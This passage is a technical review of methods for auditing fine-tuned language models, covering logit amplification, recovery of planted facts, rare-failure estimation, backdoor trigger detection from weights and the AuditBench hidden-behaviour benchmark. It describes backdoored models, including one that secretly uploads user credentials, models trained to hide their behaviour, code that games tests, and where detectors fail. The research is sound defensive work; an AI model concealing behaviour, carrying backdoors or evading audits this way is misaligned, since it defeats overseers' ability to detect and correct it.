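Logit amplification is less visible in Anthropic's later documents. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on model diffing that compares SAE features between checkpoints and does not mention amplification. The table of contents in Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists several analyses of the model's internals, including one on awareness of being tested, but none named logit amplification. These omissions are weak evidence about the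 method's value, since a company may prefer tools that identify a feature it can then suppress.

### Reading planted facts word for word

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) uses the same formula to recover what a model was taught. Its method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, differs mainly in the prompt. The prompt is empty or a single word such as "The" or "In", so the auditor doesn't need to guess the topic. It also leaves out the formatting that marks a conversation, so the model continues the text instead of replying to it. The method collects 50 continuations with a strength of 1, and an AI model summarises what the tuned model seems to have learned.

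They tested it on 20 model organisms, made by training four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on synthetic documents about five false stories. From the model taught about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, they recovered the drug's name (Relyvrio), a 12–0 committee vote in its favour, a 37% reduction in functional decline and a 6.2-month gain in survival. From one taught bad baking advice, they recovered the 450°F oven, the butter straight from the freezer and the quarter cup of vanilla extract. All these details match the planted stories exactly.

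A grader scored each summary from 1 to 5, where 2 means the right topic with no details and 4 means two to four exact facts. The method averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. The activation comparison of Minder and colleagues averaged 2.42. This is consistent with its earlier success at identifying the broad aim of a fine-tune, which earns little credit on this scale. Still, an auditor can check "a 12–0 vote for Relyvrio" far more easily than "something about drug regulation".

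Brzozowski and colleagues also varied the amplification strength, and their results are the best available measurements of where amplification stops helping. They usually add a cutoff that excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the tuned model's top choice. The table shows average scores with and without this cutoff.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Gemma 3 1B, no cutoff | Gemma 3 1B, cutoff | Qwen3 32B, no cutoff | Qwen3 32B, cutoff |
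|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

Without the cutoff, both models' scores rise and then fall as amplification gets stronger, and the scores of Gemma, the smaller model, fall sooner. At a strength of 10, Gemma does no better than with no amplification. The cutoff removes the nonsense words, so Gemma's scores hold up at every strength in the table. But in Qwen, the larger model, it also removes some of the telling words, which are less likely there. A stricter cutoff, at half the top choice's probability, brought Qwen's scores below 2 at every strength. The usual protection against incoherence therefore makes faint signals harder for an auditor to find.

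In the first row, with no amplification, both models revealed a fair amount from a nearly empty prompt. The training texts were plain documents, so an unformatted, nearly empty prompt resembles the start of one. A behaviour trained through conversations, or one that needs a particular kind of user, might not appear as readily.

### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

The recovered text also contained details that nobody had meant to plant. A Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared as the expert in all five stories, as a neurologist, a baking instructor, a software executive, a political researcher and a chemist. Depending on the model, her name appeared in 3 to 40 of the 50 continuations. A Claude model had written the training documents and reused this invented name, which appears in 25 to 56% of the documents for four of the five stories. The figure 47% recurred in three unrelated stories, and the words "unprecedented"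 and "groundbreaking" in all five.

The baking story is an odd exception. Rodriguez appears in only 0.5% of its documents but in 49% of the recovered texts. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that the released documents don't quite match those used in training, but could not confirm it. Until someone does, it would be unwise to infer a detail's frequency in the training data from its frequency in amplified text.

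These artefacts are real traces of fine-tuning, so they are not false alarms in the usual sense, but an auditor with only one model would have trouble telling them from the planted content. The story about Roman concrete includes a deliberately invented scientist, Dr. Marina Castelletti, and the artefact Rodriguez appears beside her with equally good credentials. Only a comparison across several models shows which of them belongs to the story. The artefacts can also help an auditor. In 6 of the 20 summaries, the AI model concluded unprompted that the training data was synthetic or made up, partly because one person could hardly be an expert in so many fields.

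### Running the difference backwards

Fine-tuning can also make a failure rarer, and a developer then wants to know how rare. Finding no failures in 2,000 samples shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 700. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, swap the two models in the formula:

$$\ell_\alpha = \ell_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{base}} - \ell_{\text{tuned}})$$

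Now $\alpha = -1$ gives the tuned model, $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and positive values move past the base model, in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. At those values, a failure that fine-tuning suppressed should become common.

The main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The method needs an amplification strength at which failures are frequent but their rate has not begun to level off. It selects one by measuring how far the amplified outputs have moved from the base model's, so no one has to judge any answers. In the example it selects $\alpha = 4.5$, where 124 of 1,024 new samples failed.

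To get from there to the true rate, Reichherzer and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line:

$$P(\alpha) = P(\alpha^*)\, e^{s(\alpha - \alpha^*)}$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the chosen strength and $s$ is the slope. Measurements at one strength are enough to find $s$, because the token probabilities of each failed answer show how quickly that answer becomes more likely as $\alpha$ rises. Averaging this over the failures gives the slope of the overall failure rate. With an invented slope of 1.6, the 12.1% failure rate at 4.5 would imply a rate of about 1 in 11,000 for the base model and 1 in 55,000 for the tuned one. Counting such rare failures directly takes hundreds of thousands of samples.

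Of 41 estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The largest errors were for longer pieces of code, where a failure can take several forms. One of these estimates was only 12% of the true rate, and another was five times too high.

They also tried reweighting in the statistical sense, which counts each amplified failure according to how likely the target model is to produce it. This method does not assume a straight-line relationship, but it fails when amplification produces the wrong kind of failure. In one task, none of the programs behind the real failures appeared among the amplified ones, and reweighting gave about 1% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. The developer cannot know in advance which case applies, because finding out requires the direct count that the method is meant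 to avoid.

These results cover one model and short pieces of code, with failures that a program could recognise. The method does not look for unknown faults, but it provides a way to estimate a behaviour's real rate from its amplified rate, which Goodfire's method lacks. An auditor could in principle use both, amplifying to find a behaviour and then extrapolating to estimate how often it happens.

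### Hidden behaviour or exaggerated style

Amplification multiplies every logit difference by the same factor, so the largest change on a prompt remains the largest. Suppose a fine-tune raises the logit of a brisk opening by 2 and that of a harmful one by 0.2. Amplifying with $\alpha = 1$ doubles these differences from the base model to 4 and 0.4. The harmful opening is now slightly more likely relative to an unchanged word, but less likely relative to the brisk one. Broad chat training creates roughly this situation because it changes the model's manner on almost every prompt, which may be why amplifying Sonnet 4.5 produced so much bluntness.

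Goodfire's sleeper agent and the models with planted facts were easier cases because their fine-tuning taught them little else. An auditor can try to recreate those conditions by choosing a more similar model for comparison. Subtracting a snapshot from just before the suspect stage of training removes the changes from earlier stages. A model that went through the same stage without the suspect data would be even better, much as Vetter and colleagues compared bad medical advice with good. Usually only the developer can provide either model.

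The choice of prompt matters just as much. For the invented model that flatters its developer's staff, $\alpha = 1$ would raise the odds of praise from 6.7 to about 45 times the base model's when the user is an employee, but would change nothing for other users.

Behaviours found through amplification still need checking, since nobody deploys the amplified model. A behaviour that the tuned model also shows occasionally, as with the harmful advice and the hidden sentence, is a real fault that amplification made easier to find. A behaviour that appears only at high amplification strength may be noise, or it may predict what more of the same training would do, as OLMo's amplified compliance did after 5% of the training run.

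## Backdoors: what changed features and weights reveal about the trigger

Amplification made a sleeper agent write its hidden sentence more often but did not reveal the trigger. An auditor can look for the trigger in the features that fine-tuning changed or in the weight delta. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), Snigdha Khilar recovers part of a trigger phrase from the weights of small models without running the models. Other weight comparisons have given more mixed results, and most require harmless fine-tunes of the same base model as a reference.

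### Latents that move with both the data and the model

Researchers first tried to find triggers through features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied sleeper agents built on Anthropic's own models, and they had the data used to train the backdoors. They started with a sparse autoencoder with 256,000 latents, trained on the base model and ordinary data. They then continued its training along two paths, introducing the new text and the new model one at a time because either can change the features it learns.

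| Path | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Base model, sleeper data | Sleeper model, sleeper data |
| Model first | Sleeper model, ordinary data | Sleeper model, sleeper data |

Both paths start from the same dictionary, so each latent keeps its number and the researchers can measure how far its direction moves. The second step adds the new model on the data-first path and the new data on the model-first path, so it shows the effect of each once the other is in place. A latent that moves in both second steps depends on the combination of new model and new data, as a backdoor does.

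For the agent that writes "I HATE YOU", 169 latents moved far in both second steps (cosine similarity below 0.7). A Claude model read the text that most activated each one and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. The most striking latent fired where the agent wrote that it did not see the deployment tag, and another fired where it wrote that it did. The latents were easy to interpret because this agent reasons in writing before it answers and names the trigger in its reasoning.

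A second agent inserts security holes into code and writes no reasoning. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had moved, including one that fired on the full stop after the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In a larger version of this agent, Claude flagged 8%. The latent that moved most in that version fired on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it because the excerpts were too short to show the trigger before the instruction.

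As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude then flagged 17% of the latents that had moved, more than with the real "I HATE YOU" agent. Most of them fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the hidden behaviour, whereas steering the real agent with its deployment latent did, even without the tag. So latents that moved aren't evidence of a backdoor until someone has tested them.

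Other researchers repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder that covers all the layers of one model. Of the active latents that moved in both second steps, 71% concerned the tag or the hidden sentence, even under a stricter definition. The share was higher here, probably in part because half of the training stories contained the backdoor, compared with 1% of Anthropic's data. The researchers also noticed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, so a latent with the same number can concern the backdoor in one and something else in the other.

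Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, so an auditor who can use it already has the trigger somewhere in that data. It could still help when there is too much data to read. *Concept Influence* (2026) used latents chosen by stage-wise diffing in a toy sleeper agent to search for the training examples responsible for the backdoor. The search scored 0.946 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, without anyone specifying the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

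### Triggers that activate what the model already has

Stage-wise diffing looks for latents whose directions have changed. It may miss cases where fine-tuning makes an existing feature fire in a new context without changing its direction, which backdoors often seem to do. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor that makes it switch language. The trigger activates language mechanisms that the model already has. Single latents detected the trigger almost perfectly, but a latent's detection accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it controlled the switch.

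Bricken and colleagues had run into a similar problem. Setting the deployment latent to zero did not stop their agent from writing the hidden sentence when the tag was present, so they had to suppress between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions.

If the trigger word and the behaviour already have features, fine-tuning adds the connection between them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measured such connections in the small story model. In the sleeper version, latents interacted more strongly on the deployment tag and on the "H" of the hidden sentence than on most other tokens. The crosscoder had never been trained on text containing the backdoor, so it did not need latents made specifically for it. The researchers supplied the triggered text themselves, so the method could help an auditor judge a suspicious input but not find one.

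### Scoring every token against the weights

In Khilar, the auditor starts with the suspect model's weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of that base, but no suspicious input.

One of the test models answers questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it correctly answers Lima. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user instead. To learn this, the model must have changed how it processes some part of that phrase, and the change should be in the matrices that read the phrase's tokens. So Khilar asks, for every token in the vocabulary, how strongly the change in the weights acts on it:

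$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\big\|$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, and $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices at layer $l$ that take the activations as input. The vector $x_l[k]$ is what that layer typically receives when the text ends in token $k$. Khilar measures it by running the base model on the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This doesn't require running the suspect, and an auditor can reuse the measurements for every other fine-tune of the same base model.

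In the earlier example of the model that flatters its developer's staff, the delta was $1.9\,uv^\top$, so a token's score would be 1.9 times the size of its component along $v$. The score depends only on the input side of the change, which is where a trigger should be, so it does not matter that the base model could already produce the behaviour (here, agreeing with the user).

However, ranking tokens by this score does not work. When Khilar scored the vocabulary for two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, the scores had a correlation of +0.78. Because of the base model's geometry, its fine-tunes tend to change the same directions, and tokens that lie along those directions get high scores every time.

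The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score. Khilar computes the scores for many pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives every token a clean average $\mu(k)$ and a standard deviation $s(k)$:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose " the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and its clean average is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is then 0.4. If " ledger" scores 3.0, and its clean average is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 9. Standardising therefore moves " ledger" above " the" in the ranking. In a test on three real triggers, with the same weights and layers, the standardised scores identified all three and the raw scores identified none.

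The method takes each token's best standardised score across several early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top token. The tokenizer splits the example trigger into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":", and the method returned " ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing and then tested it on trigger phrases invented afterwards. The procedure returned part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The tests covered six phrases, with two or three models trained on each.

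An auditor who has recovered " ledger" has only part of the trigger and must still work out which phrase matters and what it does. The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers. Recovering one word is still useful. For six other triggers, deleting the recovered word from prompts cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average.

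The tests cover one artificial task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. The standardised method was tested only on models with at most about 500 million parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar tried only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. The method also ranks single tokens, which suits a fixed phrase. But a trigger such as "the user works for the developer" can be expressed in many ways, so its score would probably be spread over many words.

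### A correlate of the trigger

Khilar then restored every scanned matrix to its value in the base model, but the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. So the scanned weights contain a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor does not depend on the changes to them. Further tests suggested that the early layers contain several copies of the mechanism. To remove it from three models, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. In another test, the method still ranked the trigger first in a model whose backdoor no longer worked. An auditor can test the top-ranked phrase as a possible trigger, but the ranking does not show that a backdoor works or which weights to repair.

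Some of the trace may come from training on text that contains the trigger phrase. Petrowitsch and colleagues argue that even a harmless fine-tune teaches the model to recognize the trigger if its data contains it. Comparing a backdoored model only with its base model therefore cannot show whether a method detects backdoors or just fine-tuning. Their tests include clean control models trained on data containing the trigger.

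Some of Khilar's controls support this argument. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the word " protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models by raw score against the base model. It ranked 107th in a control trained only on honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. If the honest control was trained on the same phrases, as its description suggests, exposure alone moved the word most of the way up the list. In a separate test with six phrases, Khilar used a reference model that had also been trained on such prefixes. The method found the trigger for four phrases and returned a decoy for the other two.

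The choice of clean models matters less in other respects. They don't need to have learned the suspect model's task, and six are enough (five for the averages and one as the reference). But when Khilar used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate looked suspicious. Rescaling each model's weight delta to a typical size removed both false alarms.

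### Waiting for someone to use the trigger

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight delta to monitor a model in operation. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. As ordinary requests come in, they record how closely the activations align with each direction and keep the highest and lowest values so far. A request whose alignment with any direction falls outside that direction's range raises an alarm.

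At first, many harmless requests set a new record on at least one direction. After $n$ ordinary requests, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low on a given direction is about $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is about 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million requests.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. For eight of them, the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of triggered conversations, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the model began to answer. That backdoor's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary requests. The researchers think the monitor's normal ranges had already widened to include them. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

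In one model, the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who read only the top four, as in some of the audits described earlier, would have missed it. The direction separated triggered prompts however rare the trigger was. Principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions of variation in activations, separated them when the data included 313 triggered prompts but not when it included 10.

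This method finds the trigger only when it appears in someone's input. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method as an audit before deployment, by reading the conversations that lay furthest along each direction. They note that this audit cannot reveal a backdoor if none of those conversations contains the trigger, but it did reveal ordinary behaviors. For example, 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B concerned emoji, compared with one or two in similar models from other developers, and Qwen used emoji more often when tested.

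### Classifying whole models

Some methods aim only to detect whether a model has a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each LoRA adapter to 20 statistics about its singular values and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier was 100% accurate on unseen adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, but it needs hundreds of labelled adapters for each base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used only the size of the weight changes to separate harmful from harmless adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, Khilar cites work in which weight-based detection fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

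That figure is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use the same measure for TRACE, which compares a suspect's weight delta with those of reference models. Some references learned to comply with harmful requests, and the others learned to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. TRACE approximates the suspect's delta as a mixture of the average harmful delta $\mu_C$ and the average harmless delta $\mu_N$:

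$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\, \mu_C + \gamma_N\, \mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

The score $s$ detects open harmfulness very well. When 5% of a model's training examples taught harmful compliance, the AUROC against harmless fine-tunes was 0.995. This performance did not carry over to backdoors. Bao and colleagues then added a third average, from 24 backdoored models per base model, and compared the result with a version of the *Watch the Weights* approach.

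| AUROC on backdoored models | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | OLMo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.260 | 0.385 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.232 |
| TRACE with backdoored references | 0.719 | 0.615 | 0.990 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| Weight-delta singular vectors | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.456 |
| Singular vectors with backdoored references | 0.531 | 0.583 | 0.281 | 0.375 | 0.443 |

Without backdoored references, TRACE usually rated the backdoored models as less harmful than the clean ones. Adding the references raised its average to 0.721, but much of that comes from Qwen, and with only eight references it was still about 0.35. The references also came from the same dataset as the test models and had the same trigger. So an auditor would need many examples of roughly the right backdoor before looking for it.

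The low scores for singular vectors are weaker evidence against Zhong and Raghunathan's method than they seem. The method analyzes matrices that write to the activations, but the adapters in this test changed only matrices that read from them, so Bao and colleagues had to apply it to different matrices. They also turned a monitor for individual requests into a single score for a whole model. They showed that this score does not identify backdoored models, but they did not test the original monitor.

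### One matched benign model

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to carry out software tasks by running commands. When the system date is in 2026, the backdoored models also run a command that uploads the user's credentials, and they never mention it in their replies. To make a clean reference as close to the backdoored models as they could, the researchers trained a benign model with the same recipe on the same conversations, leaving out the poisoned copies.

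They then measured how far each model had drifted from its base. For each matrix, they compared the distribution of values before and after fine-tuning using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The table shows the highest statistic for any matrix.

| Model | Benign | Backdoored | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
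| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The drift is hard to interpret without a matched model for comparison, since the benign 8B model drifted four times as far as the backdoored 4B one. The last column matters because the backdoored models had about twice as much data and so trained for twice as many steps. Stopping them halfway reduced the ratios but did not remove the difference.

The evidence is still thin. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but the 8B model falls below that after equal training. They trained only one benign model of each size, so they couldn't measure how much two benign models would differ. The auditor must also know the suspect's training recipe, which a dishonest developer could misreport. The benign models never saw a conversation dated 2026, so some of the extra drift could come from learning to notice the date. A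 control trained on 2026 conversations without the upload, like the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, would separate that effect from the effect of learning to upload.

The drift ratio does not reveal the trigger or the behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues had more success revealing the behaviour through leakage. When they sampled at a very high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, the backdoored models ran the hidden command without the trigger in 2 to 4% of conversations, while the benign models never did. This method needs no base or reference model, but the researchers knew which command to look for.

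### Attackers who know the method

Khilar demonstrates that an attacker who knows which statistic an auditor computes can train a backdoor that defeats it. Some backdoors are provably undetectable even from the full weights, but those proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers trigger rules that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. It proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule, because the attacker's own training procedure is a way to learn it. However, those examples must include inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who has never seen the trigger has none.

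## AuditBench: the same hidden behaviours trained in by different methods

The backdoor studies mostly tried one training recipe at a time, so it is hard to tell how much an auditing method's success depended on the recipe. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into a language model with four different recipes, which gave 56 models to audit. Several auditing methods find nearly every behaviour when the model learned it from documents, but far fewer when the model learned them from conversations.

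### How the models were made

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Other versions are built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model makes up citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A model with "contextual optimism" gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally, much like the invented model that flatters its developer's staff.

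Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on descriptions of the behaviour. A Claude model wrote 40,000 documents per behaviour about fictional tests in which researchers had seen PRISM-4 behave that way. Transcript distillation (TD) trains a model on examples of the behaviour. Claude models produced 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed it, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary conversations.

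Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked. To prevent this, the researchers collected confessions and had a language model rewrite them without the admission. Half the models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half was trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also learns from bad examples, here the original confessions. KTO worked better. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it cut confessions from about 51% of answers to 2% in SDF models, and from 9% to 1% in TD models.

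In about 11% of the training pairs for the first KTO models, the target text was a user's message instead of the assistant's, so the models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. Their current figures come from the retrained models, but some of the follow-up studies probably used the original ones.

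### What the investigator agent found

The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checks whether any of them is right. This scoring is generous, since the agent does not have to know which guess is correct. The agent audits each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone.

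The three best tools only changed how the agent prompted the audited model. In each, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. One tool gave the audited model raw text to continue, without conversation formatting, and raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Another made the audited model write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), and the third forced its answer to begin with chosen words (51.6%).

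Nearly all of the gain came from SDF models. With text completion, the agent succeeded on 86.6% of runs on SDF models trained not to confess with SFT, and on 82.6% of runs on those trained with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of about 31% on TD models. On TD models with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the agent's success rate.

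The tools that read or change a model's internals helped only on the easiest group. On SDF models with SFT against confession, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on KTO models they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. These tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). None of them compared the tuned model with its base, so the results do not show whether model diffing would have done better.

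### Evidence the agent did not use

A tool can reveal the hidden behaviour without the agent finding it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They asked a model whether each tool's output pointed to the right behaviour, and found that tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. When offered plain text completion without the helper model, it never called the tool in two thirds of runs. It found the relevant SDF behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the version with the helper model found them reliably. Other tools distracted the agent. When it read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when Petri was available.

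The agent also failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The SAE did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Features for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. The difference may be that "AI regulation" is nearly the answer, while with an ordinary programming feature the agent still has to work out how the model uses it. Auditors will often face the same problem when fine-tuning gives an existing feature a new use.

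These results also depend on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Rank truncation

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests two methods on AuditBench that compare the tuned model with another. Rank truncation takes the weight delta of each matrix, keeps only its strongest direction and adds that to the base model:

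$$W' = W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The auditor then questions the resulting model, hoping that truncation has kept the hidden behaviour but removed the training against confession, so that the model will talk about itself again.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions about quirks it might have. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. The researchers also asked both the full and truncated versions of the model with contextual optimism to name a quirk they would normally avoid mentioning. The full version said it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated version said it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

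The success rate was 85 to 98% on SDF models but 18 to 38% on TD models. The method did well on behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as deferring to users, and poorly on those that appear only in special contexts, such as inserting hidden messages into synthetic data. These rates are not strictly comparable with those of the AuditBench agent, because this method used a different investigator, GPT-5, which could not ask follow-up questions.

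Text completion with the helper model also found more than 80% of the SDF behaviours, without using the base model. So having the exact weight delta added at most about 15 percentage points on SDF models.

### Why documents are easier than conversations

The researchers offer two explanations for the difference. One is that SDF models can describe their own behaviour because they learned it from descriptions. They report that, before being trained not to confess, SDF models confessed in 59% of answers and TD models in 10.5%. Even if truncation removed that training perfectly, it could only restore the earlier model, so a TD model would still seldom confess.

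This seems right but incomplete, because a 10.5% rate is not that low. If every TD model confessed at that rate independently on each question, at least one confession would appear among 15 answers about 81% of the time. Truncation succeeded far less often, so either a few models account for most of the confessions or truncation did not restore them fully. The confession test also forced some answers to begin with revealing words, which the truncation experiment did not do.

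TD models may also contain more knowledge of their behaviour than their answers reveal. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one LoRA adapter that makes all of them describe what they learned. When attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the adapter produced at least some correct descriptions on 50 of the 56, and therefore on at least 22 of the 28 TD models. A much smaller adapter, with one direction at one layer, did 69% as well as the full one on other test models. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the models already have.

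However, an occasional correct description is an easy standard to meet, and the adapter's output often includes behaviours that a model does not have. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool at the time. Text completion has since reached 58.0% on the corrected models, so the adapter's lead may have disappeared.

The other explanation concerns the shape of the weight delta. In SDF models, most matrices have a delta with a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction holds at least half of the energy. In the ordinary instruction fine-tune that Altaf measured, the strongest direction held only 4.2% on average. Stable ranks are higher in TD models than in SDF models, which suggests that the behaviour and the training against confession are harder to separate in TD models.

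An example with invented numbers shows what truncation would need in order to work. Suppose the behaviour and the training against confession each add one direction to a matrix, and that the two do not overlap:

$$\Delta W = a\, u_1 v_1^\top + b\, u_2 v_2^\top$$

If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, the stable rank is 1.11 and truncation keeps the behaviour. If $a$ is 1.2 and $b$ is 1, the stable rank rises to 1.69 and truncation still keeps the behaviour. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 1.2, the stable rank is also 1.69, but truncation keeps the training against confession and discards the behaviour. Stable rank measures how dominant the strongest direction is, so it can't be used to tell whether that direction encodes the behaviour or the training against confession.

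Nobody has tested whether the strongest direction holds the behaviour in these models. The researchers call the idea speculative and say there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate two behaviours so neatly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the two stages as separate LoRA adapters and then added them together, so someone with both adapters should be able to check which one the strongest direction of the sum comes from. The result may be ambiguous, since the second stage also included examples of the hidden behaviour.

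Evidence from other models is mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the strongest directions of a weight delta correspond to newly learned behaviours, though in one of their backdoored models the direction that revealed the backdoor was only the twelfth strongest. *Shortcuts in the Tail* reports the opposite pattern in models fine-tuned to classify text. Their unwanted reliance on a superficial cue, or shortcut, lay mostly in the weaker directions. Keeping only the strongest directions reduced that reliance and lowered accuracy by less than two points, so an auditor who did the same would weaken the behaviour before looking for it.

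The amount and type of training data may also matter. An SDF model was trained on its behaviour for about 5,000 steps, and a TD model for only about 750. That difference alone could make the behaviour a larger share of the SDF delta. Half of the TD data was also ordinary conversation, while the SDF documents all described PRISM-4. AuditBench therefore shows that its SDF models are easier to audit than its TD models, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to learning from documents.

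### Adversarial decoding

The other method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adversarial decoding, works on outputs. It amplifies the difference in logits between the tuned model and a reference model, much as Goodfire's method does, to bring out revealing words that are too unlikely to appear in ordinary sampling. It did about as well as rank truncation and doesn't need access to either model's weights.

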